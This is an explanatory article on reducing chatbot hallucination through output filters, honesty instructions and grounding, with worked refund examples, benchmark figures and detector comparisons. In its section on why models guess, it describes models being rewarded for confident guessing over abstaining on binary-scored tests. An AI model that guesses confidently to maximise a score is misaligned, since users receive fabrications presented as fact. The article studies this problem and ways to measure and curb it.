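# Output filters, tone instructions and grounding as ways to reduce chatbot hallucination

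## What hallucination is and where each defence acts

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text which words tend to follow which and uses those patterns to write its answers. The answers are nearly always fluent, but some contain hallucinations, which are statements presented as fact that have no support in the sources given to the model or in reliable evidence. Examples include an invented court case, a wrong birthday, and a refund rule that the company never had.

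Developers try to reduce hallucination in several ways. An output filter checks a finished answer and can block it. Instructions and further training change how the model phrases its answers, or when it declines to answer. Grounding ties an answer to identifiable evidence, such as a company document, a search result or a tool's output.

### Unsupported is not the same as false

Researchers define hallucination differently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the word for plausible falsehoods, and mention a common alternative, text that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt. *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), includes both definitions. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, want a narrower definition that excludes wrong answers if they are honestly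 hedged and counts only confident errors.

The choice matters because falsehood and lack of support don't always occur together. For example, a customer who bought a kettle from an online shop 40 days ago asks the shop's chatbot how long she has to return it for a refund. The shop's current rule allows 30 days.

| Text supplied to the model | Chatbot's answer | Supported by that text? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
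| Current policy: 30 days | 30 days | Yes | Yes |
| Outdated policy: 60 days | 60 days | Yes | No |
| Delivery page, silent on refunds | 30 days | No | Yes |
| Current policy: 30 days | 90 days | No | No |

In the second row, the answer is faithful to a wrong document, so the customer posts her kettle back and gets no refund. In the third row, the model has guessed, and the guess happens to be right for this shop, but it would mislead customers of a shop that allows 14 days. A study that scores answers against the supplied text would pass the second row and fail the third, while one that scores them against real-world facts would do the reverse.

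Researchers call the fourth row an intrinsic hallucination, because the answer contradicts the text the model was given. Extrinsic hallucinations contradict the training data or outside reality. Even very simple questions can produce intrinsic hallucinations. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it returned 2 or 3 in ten separate trials.

### Why models guess

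Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to two stages of a model's development. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Their argument turns the model into a sorting device. Take any statement, look at the probability that the model assigns to it, and label the statement valid if the probability exceeds a set threshold. A model that sorts badly must also generate badly, and the proof gives the relation, up to small correction terms:

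error rate in generation ≳ 2 × error rate in sorting valid statements from invalid ones

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, which make correct spellings easy to tell from incorrect ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday wasn't in the training text, the model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. For arbitrary facts like this, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

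Hallucination is still not inevitable in a finished product, since a model can always answer "I don't know". But in the second stage, developers select models partly on test scores, and most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and an abstention earns zero, so guessing gives a higher expected score even when the chance of being right is 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

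With a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, the average gain from guessing is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. A penalty of 3 points makes guessing worthwhile only above 75% confidence, and a penalty of 9 only above 90%. Access to a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing is still rewarded whenever the search finds nothing.

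The mathematics of the first stage is sound within its simplified setting. The second stage rests more on inference, because the experiments score existing models under different rules rather than training new models under each rule to see whether they become more honest. Yona and colleagues also doubt that incentives are the only problem. They conjecture that models often cannot distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. If so, better scoring would lead models to abstain more, but many of the abstentions would replace right answers.

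### One question from start to finish

The kettle question passes through several steps before the customer sees a reply, and different defences act at different steps. Not every chatbot has all of these steps.

1. **System prompt.** Before the customer writes anything, the developer gives the model standing instructions. Some concern manner, such as "be warm and brief"; this is tone tuning. Others concern evidence, such as "say so if the policy text does not settle the question"; this is an honesty instruction. Developers can also train either habit into the model beforehand.
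2. **Retrieval.** Software finds documents that look relevant to the question, here perhaps the refund policy, and places them in the model's input.
3. **Draft.** The model writes an answer from the question, the instructions and the documents.
4. **Verification.** A further step looks up evidence for the claims in the draft and corrects the draft accordingly. It might compare "60 days" with the policy now in force.
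5. **Output filter.** A check on the finished answer passes it, cuts parts of it, withholds it or orders a new attempt. The filter adds no evidence. One common kind, the groundedness check, tests whether the answer follows from a given source text.
6. **Delivery.** The customer receives an answer or an abstention, possibly with an offer to pass her on to the shop's staff.

Whether a defence catches a hallucination depends on what went wrong earlier. If retrieval brings up the outdated page, the draft gives 60 days and a groundedness check against that same page passes it. This is a miss, a hallucination that the filter lets through. Verification would catch the error, but only if it consulted the current policy. If retrieval finds the right page and the model writes 90 days anyway, the groundedness check can catch the error because it has the correct text to compare against. If retrieval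 finds nothing on refunds, much depends on whether the honesty instruction gets the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. A filter can also flag a sound answer, which is a false alarm. These gaps are the main reason to combine methods into a layered defence.

A real refund question of this kind led to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which the airline reduces after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to an Air Canada page with the policy, which excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt booked flights to Toronto and back, applied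 within the week, and spent months trying to get the money. An airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, including what the chatbot said, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages.

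The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so the case does not prove that a language model invented the rule. The reply could also have come from a script that nobody had updated. Either way, the link to the correct page did not protect the airline, although a groundedness check against that page could have caught the contradiction.

### What a hallucination rate counts

Studies of these defences report results as rates, often with different denominators. Suppose the shop's chatbot receives 100 questions. It declines 20, answers 60 correctly and answers 20 wrongly. Each of the 80 answers makes five claims, and each wrong answer contains exactly one false claim, the name of a form or service that does not exist. The answers mention 40 different names in total, including four invented ones that are repeated across the 20 wrong answers.

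| Errors counted per | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 20 of 400 | 5% |
| Distinct name | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Question asked | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Answer given | 20 of 80 | 25% |
| Question not answered correctly | 20 of 40 | 50% |

Every row describes the same chatbot, so a developer who reports a 5% rate and a critic who reports 50% are both right. Comparing rates before and after a change within one study is much safer than comparing levels across studies. Even then, a method that makes the chatbot decline to answer more often reduces the number of answers, which changes the rate's denominator.

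Real models show the same spread. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and gave no answer to 63.2%. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and gave no answer to 2.6%. The error rates for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini are 21% and 77% of all questions, 57% and 79% of answers given, and 25% and 97% of questions not answered correctly. The gap between the models is therefore 56, 22 or 72 percentage points, depending on the denominator. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, despite making far more errors.

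Settings also matter. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, lists an error rate of 26% and an abstention rate of 52% for gpt-5-thinking-mini on the same test.

The last row of the table is the measure behind AA-Omniscience, a widely cited benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, models answer difficult factual questions without any tools, under an instruction to answer only if confident. A grading model sorts the replies into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*). Two of the resulting measures are:

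hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The first formula leaves out correct answers. The effect can be seen in the current edition of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy. In the results as of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which means it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Dividing that 12% by the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. A reader who took this rate for the share of its answers that are wrong would overstate that share more than fourfold. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* warned readers against this mistake when an earlier Google model recorded a rate of 91%.

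The lowest rate in the current results is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest, at 8%. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%. By the formula, it abstained or gave a partly correct answer on 99 of every 100 questions that it failed to answer correctly. The rate does not measure how many questions it answered correctly.

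### Why every rate needs coverage beside it

Any chatbot can reach a hallucination rate of zero by declining every question. Jackson and colleagues note that such a model would also have had a net score of 0 on the original AA-Omniscience, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested. An error rate therefore means little without coverage, the share of questions for which the user receives an answer. Coverage includes wrong answers, so it needs to be read alongside accuracy.

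Withholding low-confidence answers reduces errors, but it can also remove many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and withholds those in which it has least confidence. To bring the error rate down to 5%, it had to discard 52% of its correct answers. Out of 100 questions, it would withhold 39 of its 75 right answers and most of its wrong ones, leaving about 40% of the questions answered. The número of correct answers lost depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong, which researchers measure on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The simulated model scored 0.71. Published methods mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions, and even at 0.85 the model would discard about 28% of its correct answers.

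The measured trade-off was more favourable in the SimpleQA experiments of Kalai and colleagues. They had a model answer each question twice, asked the same model whether the two answers agreed, and counted any disagreement as an abstention. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, while correct answers fell from 71% to 61% and the share of questions answered fell from about 99% to 70%. A shop that must pay for its chatbot's mistakes might well accept that trade-off, even though the model would score ten points lower on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

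## How filters detect unsupported answers

Output filters use two main methods to identify answers to withhold. Some compare the answer with a source text. Others work without a source and look for signs that the model was guessing, such as different answers to the same question.

### Comparing the answer with a source

A model given the right document can still add claims that aren't in it. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, cite a test by the company Vectara in which models summarise a supplied text. In October 2026, the latest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% on that test.

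A groundedness check looks for such additions. Suppose the shop's policy page says, "Customers may return goods within 30 days for a refund. We refund the card used for payment." The chatbot has this page but drafts this reply: "You have 90 days to return your kettle. We'll refund the card you paid with, and you'll need the receipt." A typical check has four steps.

1. Split the reply into claims. Here there are three: the limit is 90 days, the refund goes to the card, and the customer needs a receipt.
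2. Find the passage in the source that is closest to each claim. For the 90-day limit this is the first sentence of the policy. With a page this short, the software can also use the whole text.
3. Score how likely it is that the passage entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. The scores might be 0.02 for the 90-day limit, 0.97 for the card and 0.10 for the receipt.
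4. Compare each score with a threshold that the developer has chosen. With a threshold of 0.7, only the claim about the card passes.

The policy contradicts the 90-day limit but doesn't mention receipts. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) gives contradicted and unmentioned claims the same label, so its checker would flag the receipt claim even if the shop does ask for receipts.

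*GSAR* (2026) describes two well-known checkers that skip steps. RAGAS splits an answer into small statements and uses a language model to work out what fraction of them the retrieved text supports, which would be one third for the kettle reply. Vectara's classifier labels the whole text as either hallucinated or not.

Splitting a text into parts to check it matters most when the text is long and nearly all correct. Hobbs and Hinson's checker, GauntletScore, asks up to three models from different providers about each part of a claim. On summaries of full-length news articles, it detected 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of the three models, checking each summary as a whole, detected 21. GauntletScore correctly judged 15 summaries that the single model misjudged. In eight of them, the difference came from checking one sentence at a time, which isolated a single wrong detail.

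### How accurate groundedness checks are

Researchers usually compare these checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a given document. The test portion has 29,320 claims. About 78% of them are supported, so a checker that passed everything would be right 78% of the time without catching a single hallucination. For this reason the collection uses balanced accuracy:

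balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims passed + share of unsupported claims flagged)

A checker that passes everything scores 50% on this measure, the same as tossing a coin.

| Checker | Results from | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HalluGuard-4B | 2025 | 75.7% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 75.9% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 2025 | 77.4% |
| nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore | 2026 | 79.5% |

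MiniCheck showed in 2024 that a small model trained on artificial examples of supported and unsupported claims could match GPT-4 at this task. To train HalluGuard-4B, which is even smaller, Bergeron and colleagues generated one claim for each of 86,024 web documents, with half of the claims supported and half unsupported. The model reasons in writing before it gives a verdict and a justification. Without this reasoning, its score fell from 75.7% to 67.6%.

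By November 2026, the top five places on the public leaderboard were held by "decision models", which return a probability for each possible answer to a question instead of writing text. GauntletScore leads the best of them, nimble-v4-max, by 0.06 points, well within the margin of error of about one point either way. Hobbs and Hinson also founded the company that sells GauntletScore, though they froze the system before the test and published its output for every claim. The best published score has risen by about two points since MiniCheck-7B.

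Averaged over the 11 datasets, GauntletScore passes 81.9% of supported claims and catches 77.2% of unsupported ones. One of its component models, used alone, passes 89.1% and catches 66.6%. Their balanced accuracy differs by less than two points, but a shop would notice the difference because the component model misses about 50% more unsupported claims and wrongly flags far fewer supported ones.

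Accuracy also varies widely with the material. GauntletScore reaches 90.6% on REVEAL, a set of step-by-step reasoning chains, but only 60.0% on ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialist-written questions. The other leading systems all score between 59% and 61% on ExpertQA, so a developer can't assume that a leaderboard average will hold for the company's documents.

Even a good checker raises many false alarms when hallucinations are rare. On RAGTruth, the dataset most like a chatbot that answers from retrieved documents, HalluGuard-4B caught 984 of the 1,266 hallucinated claims. It also flagged 1,396 of the 15,045 sound claims, a false alarm rate of 9%. Because there were about 12 sound claims for every hallucinated one, 59% of the claims it flagged were sound.

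Agreement between checkers is more reliable than any one verdict. When GauntletScore's two cheaper models both judged with high confidence that a claim was supported, they were right 98.7% of the time. But such agreement settled only a fifth of the claims, and the rest needed a third, slower model.

### A deployed example

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a groundedness check as part of Guardrails, a set of filters for chatbots that run on its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the developer must supply the source, the user's question and the model's response. The check returns a grounding score, which measures whether the response follows from the source, and a relevance score, which measures whether it answers the question. Suppose a customer asks how long she has to return a kettle. "90 days" is a relevant answer,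 but it is ungrounded if the source doesn't support it. "We refund the card used for payment" doesn't answer her question, even if the source supports it.

The developer sets a threshold between 0 and 0.99 for each score. With both at 0.7, Guardrails blocks any response that scores below 0.7 on either and shows a prepared message instead. The developer can also record the result without blocking the response. A higher threshold blocks more hallucinations but also more acceptable answers.

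The check has two versions, Classic and Standard. Classic lowers a response's score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. An opening such as "I'm sorry to hear about your kettle" could therefore lower the score. AWS states that Classic does not support conversational uses, but it is the default version.

If the developer supplies several sources, the check evaluates them together, so a draft that gives 60 days for refunds might count as supported because of an outdated page, even when the current policy is also among the sources. If the chatbot displays its reply word by word, the customer may read an irrelevant answer before the check flags it as irrelevant.

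Like every groundedness check, this one needs a source to compare the answer against. If a chatbot answers from its training alone, the filter can't work until the developer adds some form of grounding.

### Why word and pattern filters can't do this job

Guardrails also includes word filters, topic filters, filters for harmful content and detectors for sensitive information, none of which tests whether a statement is true. When AWS introduced the grounding check, it described the check as "a new and fifth safeguard", according to the trade publication The Stack.

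Older filters look for features of the text itself, such as a banned word, a forbidden subject or the pattern of a card number. "You have 30 days" and "You have 90 days" are equally polite and on the same topic, so these filters treat them the same. Detecting which one is wrong requires comparing them with the policy page, which a word filter doesn't do.

A developer could add a rule that blocks any refund period other than 30 days. It would work only because the developer has copied the period from the policy into the filter and will update it whenever the policy changes. The rule would not check what the answer says about the receipt.

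Automatically comparing numbers with a source is more general but still crude. GauntletScore has such a rule, which caught 29 unsupported claims in the test but also rejected 107 supported ones.

### Checks that need no source

Without a source, a filter can only examine the model and its output. Most of these checks are based on the assumption that a model's answers vary more when it guesses than when it has learned about the subject. In the examples below, the shop's chatbot has no policy text.

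The best-known early method is SelfCheckGPT, from 2023. After the chatbot answers a question, the software has it answer the same question several more times, with some randomness in its word choice. As *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the method looks for sentences in the first answer that the other answers contradict. If the first answer gives 90 days and the others give 30, 60 and 14, the filter flags the 90.

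Answers can differ in wording without differing in meaning. "You have 90 days" and "Returns close after 90 days" should count as agreement. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, deals with this by grouping the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. In the form that *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, the software samples *K* answers and puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. The probability of a group, *p*ₖ, is its share of the *K* answers, and the entropy is:

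*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

The table applies this, with natural logarithms, to ten answers to the kettle question.

| Ten sampled answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Five say 30 days, three say 60, two say 90 | −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2) | 1.03 |
| Eight say 90 days, two say 30 | −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) | 0.50 |
| All ten say 30 days | −(1 log 1) | 0 |
| All ten say 90 days | −(1 log 1) | 0 |

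A filter with a threshold of 0.4 would flag the answers in the first two rows and pass those in the last two, although the last answer is wrong. The right threshold also depends on how the developer samples answers. Pesaranghader and Li (2026) warn in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* that too much randomness inflates the entropy and too little hides real disagreement. For a long answer, the software has to calculate the entropy of each claim separately, because a single figure for the whole answer does not show which claim is doubtful.

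A cheaper option is to prompt the model to assess its own answer. The software can request a confidence score, for instance from 0 to 1, and flag the 90-day reply if the score is low. Alternatively, it can ask whether the reply is true or false and read the probability that the model assigns to the word "False". The second method needs access to the model's probabilities, which not every provider offers.

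The last method reads the model's internal activations. As a language model processes text, each of its layers converts every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists and estimates the chance that the token belongs to a hallucination. In its simplest form:

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Here **h** is the hidden state, **w** and *b* are numbers the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ is a function that maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. At the token "90" in the refund reply, the probe might return 0.8 and trigger the filter before the model finishes its sentence.

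Producing the labelled examples takes the most work. For *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues collected about 25,000 mostly long answers from five open models. For the long answers, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date and citation and label it as supported or not. These labels contain errors. When the researchers planted known mistakes in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the details they had left unchanged.

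### What newer tests found

Researchers usually evaluate source-free checks by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound answer. Yona and colleagues' simulated model scored 0.71 on this scale, which runs from 0.5 to 1.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, with 16 detectors run on 17 datasets under the same conditions. The table gives average AUROC on question answering for two of the models tested.

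| Method | What it uses | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own statement | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | Five sampled answers | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | Five sampled answers | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Perplexity | Word probabilities in one answer | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Judging its own answer true or false | The probability of "False" | 0.72 | 0.74 |
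| SAPLMA, a trained probe | Hidden states | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the words in an answer are on average, using the model's own probabilities, so it takes almost no extra compute. It still beat both methods that generate five extra answers. On answers written from retrieved documents, semantic entropy scored 0.51 for Llama-3.1-8B, hardly better than chance. The probe did well, but it had the advantage of learning from labelled answers in the same datasets. CCS, another method that reads hidden states, reached only 0.56 on question answering with Llama-3.1-8B.

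Other studies found similar results. *BEACON* (2026) reports scores of 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.58 for the best approximation of SelfCheckGPT, while a detector that combined 31 signals reached 0.82 in its best run. Obeso and colleagues tested long factual answers from Llama-3.3-70B. Semantic entropy scored 0.71, a simple probe 0.87, and a stronger probe that also makes small adjustments to the model 0.90. With false alarms on 10% of sound details, the stronger probe caught 72% of the invented ones and semantic entropy caught 39%.

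Semantic entropy can still do well on short trivia questions. Obeso and colleagues measured 0.91 for it on one set with Llama-3.1-8B, far above the 0.63 in the table. The two studies differ in methods and question sets, so neither figure is semantic entropy's true accuracy.

Probes have practical limits too. A company that rents a closed model can't read its hidden states. It could pass the finished answer through an open model that has a probe, at extra cost. This should work nearly as well, because when Obeso and colleagues used a probe on another model's text, AUROC typically changed by only 0.02 to 0.04. A more serious limit is that the probes detect invented details, so they may miss a sentence that falsely links two real people. The researchers also didn't train the probes to catch contradictions of a supplied document, such as when the chatbot has the policy page and writes 90 days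 anyway.

### Errors that the model repeats

The last row of the entropy table, with ten identical wrong answers, shows a weakness of the whole approach. Sampling detects guesses because they vary. If the model learned a wrong fact from its training text, or has a strong tendency to write "90 days" after "refund", it will give the same wrong answer each time. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) points out that semantic entropy was meant only for arbitrary errors that change from sample to sample.

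In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested detectors separately on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied, using four models and two sets of questions. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning.

| Method | AUROC on varying errors | AUROC on repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
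| Judging its own answer true or false | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy's score falls to chance (0.5) or below. Below 0.5, it rates the repeated errors as safer than the correct answers. This can happen because the model sometimes varies a correct answer but, by definition, never varies these errors. The other methods do not depend on comparing samples, but they also lose accuracy, so repeated errors are harder to tell from correct answers even in the hidden states.

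How often a model repeats the same error across samples depends on the model and the questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's hallucinations on a reading-comprehension test were identical in all ten samples. Tan and colleagues compared models of 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. All of these models are now old, but if the pattern holds, a growing share of the errors in better models will be ones that sampling can't detect.

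Stable errors, which persist when a question is reordered or reworded, are more common in some subjects than others. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) reordered or reworded multiple-choice questions and recorded whether the model's answer changed. Most errors were stable on a set of common myths and misconceptions, but many more changed with the wording on a medical exam set. The stable medical errors can be dangerous. For a pregnant woman with possible Lyme disease, one model chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, regardless of the order of the options.

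Ganesh and colleagues also tested four source-free detectors across three question sets and 16 models. Average scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and question set, but between correct and incorrect answers in only 6. This suggests that the detectors mainly measure consistency, though comparing averages may understate how well they work on individual answers.

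The problem also arises in long answers, because once a model has written something false, it treats its own words as part of the text to continue, and later inventions can follow smoothly from the first. If the chatbot invents a "loyalty extension" to the refund period, its explanation of how to claim the extension may be much the same in every sample. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. There were also nearly four times as many of these follow-on claims as first ones.

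A second model can catch some repeated errors, because different models tend to repeat different ones. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one. When Tan and colleagues added a probe that reads the answer through a second model, AUROC on repeated errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

Retrieved documents can also make a model repeat an error. If the shop's chatbot works from the outdated policy, all ten samples will probably give 60 days as the answer, which makes the semantic entropy zero. A second model given the same page would most likely agree.

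## What blocking flagged answers achieves and costs

To estimate how often users will see hallucinations, a developer needs to know how often the model hallucinates and how many sound answers the filter blocks, as well as the filter's detection rate.

### The rate among delivered answers

Let *r* be the share of the model's answers that are hallucinations, *s* the share of hallucinations that the filter flags, and *f* the share of sound answers that it flags by mistake. If the filter withholds everything it flags, users receive two groups of answers. The misses make up *r*(1 − *s*) of the total, and the sound answers that pass make up (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*). So:

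rate among delivered answers = *r*(1 − *s*) / [*r*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose the shop's chatbot writes 1,000 answers, 100 of them hallucinations, and the filter blocks 80% of the hallucinations but also 10% of the sound answers. It lets through 20 hallucinations and 810 sound answers. The hallucination rate falls from 10% to 2.4%, coverage falls to 83%, and 90 customers lose a sound answer. The table adds two variations.

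| *r* | *s* | *f* | Hallucinations delivered | Sound answers delivered | Delivered rate | Coverage | Sound answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 20 | 810 | 2.4% | 83% | 90 |
| 40% | 80% | 10% | 80 | 540 | 12.9% | 62% | 60 |
| 10% | 77% | 23% | 23 | 693 | 3.2% | 72% | 207 |

In the second row, the same filter works on a weaker model, and about one delivered answer in eight is a hallucination. The filter multiplies the ratio of hallucinations to sound answers by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*), which is 0.22 here whatever the starting ratio, so a high ratio stays fairly high.

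The filter in the third row has a balanced accuracy of 77%, close to MiniCheck-7B's. The delivered rate is only slightly higher than in the first row, but the shop withholds more than twice as many sound answers, or 2.7 for every hallucination it stops.

If a filter flagged answers at random, *s* would equal *f* and the two would cancel out. Coverage would fall, but the hallucination rate would stay the same.

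Even a good filter can't supply correct answers that the model didn't produce. In the first row, sound answers fell from 900 to 810, and the 80 customers whose hallucinations the filter stopped still don't have an answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that filtering can remove claims from an answer but can't add any.

The formula also treats *s* and *f* as fixed, although both can change with the model. Suppose a better model hallucinates in only 5% of its answers, but a larger share of those hallucinations are errors it repeats every time, so the filter catches only half of all its hallucinations. With the same 10% false alarm rate, 2.8% of delivered answers would contain hallucinations, slightly more than with the old model.

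### Withhold, delete or warn

The simplest response to a flag is to withhold the whole answer, and the software can do this before the answer is complete. Obeso and colleagues stopped Llama-3.3-70B as soon as their probe's score for any token passed a threshold, and replaced the answer with an abstention. On SimpleQA, this made the model answer fewer questions but get a larger share of those right.

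Users don't like refusals much. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a series of correct answers, hallucinations and, in most groups, refusals. Participants were most satisfied with the correct answers, then the hallucinations, then the refusals, even though they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the correct answers. Giving a reason made refusals more acceptable only when they were rare. Participants also didn't think that a system that sometimes refused was more accurate when it did answer. The experiment used general-knowledge questions, and participants lost nothing by believing a hallucination. Still, a developer who judges a filter by satisfaction ratings may well remove it.

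The software can also delete only the flagged claims. In the kettle reply, this would remove the 90-day limit and the receipt, leaving "We'll refund the card you paid with". That is true but doesn't answer the customer's question about how long she had. Deletion works better on long answers, where plenty of claims remain. The software then has to join these into readable text, usually with a language model. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that this step can introduce new fabrications.

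A warning keeps the whole answer and lets the user decide whether to trust it. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,151 people in which chatbot answers came with confidence ratings or source labels. Both had only small effects on how people judged the chatbot, and the effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Interviews with eight users suggest one reason. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others took it as the share of the answer that was right, and one thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer.

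Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. Warnings on every answer may instead fail to reduce overreliance, since *The Transparency Trap* (2026) notes that users can stop noticing them or take them as a sign of honesty. Awareness of the risk may not be enough either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an intervention that lowered people's general trust in AI without reducing the influence of specific false claims on their reasoning.

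### Trying again without new evidence

Regenerating a flagged answer seems to avoid the loss of coverage, because the customer still gets a reply. Regeneration makes sense if the second attempt has information the first one lacked, such as the missing policy page. Otherwise the model may produce another unsupported answer, and the filter may misclassify it.

This example uses the filter from the first row of the table. In this example, the chatbot always answers 900 of the 1,000 questions correctly and always guesses wrong on the other 100, and the filter has the same chance of catching an error in each new draft.

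| Attempts allowed | Sound answers delivered | Hallucinations delivered | Delivered rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 810 | 20 | 2.4% | 83% |
| 2 | 891 | 36 | 3.9% | 93% |
| 5 | 900 | 67 | 7% | 97% |
| No limit | 900 | 100 | 10% | 100% |

If the chatbot can retry without limit after a blocked answer, hallucinations reach customers as often as they would without the filter. It might answer 90 days, then 60, then 14, until the filter misses an error, and the customer sees only the last answer. Real filters would do somewhat better, because they often catch the same error again and because some guesses are right. But even one retry nearly doubles the number of hallucinations delivered, compared with no retries.

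Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same problem in programming. They had models write programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then ran the passing programs through a much fuller set. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often, and no number of attempts could fix this, because trying again doesn't improve the basic tests. When the researchers included a penalty for wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For a weak model, it could be zero if the penalty for a wrong program was greater than the benefit of a right one.

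Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, compared several ways of handling flagged answers on the same questions. They tested three 7-billion-parameter models on two question sets, using a probe as the filter. For second attempts, the models switched to choosing words by contrasting their final layer with earlier ones. The table converts the averages to results per 100 questions.

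| Response to a flag | Right answers delivered | Wrong answers delivered | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no filter) | 42 | 58 | 0 |
| Withhold | 33 | 15 | 52 |
| Regenerate and deliver | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| Regenerate, check again, withhold if flagged | 48 | 25 | 27 |

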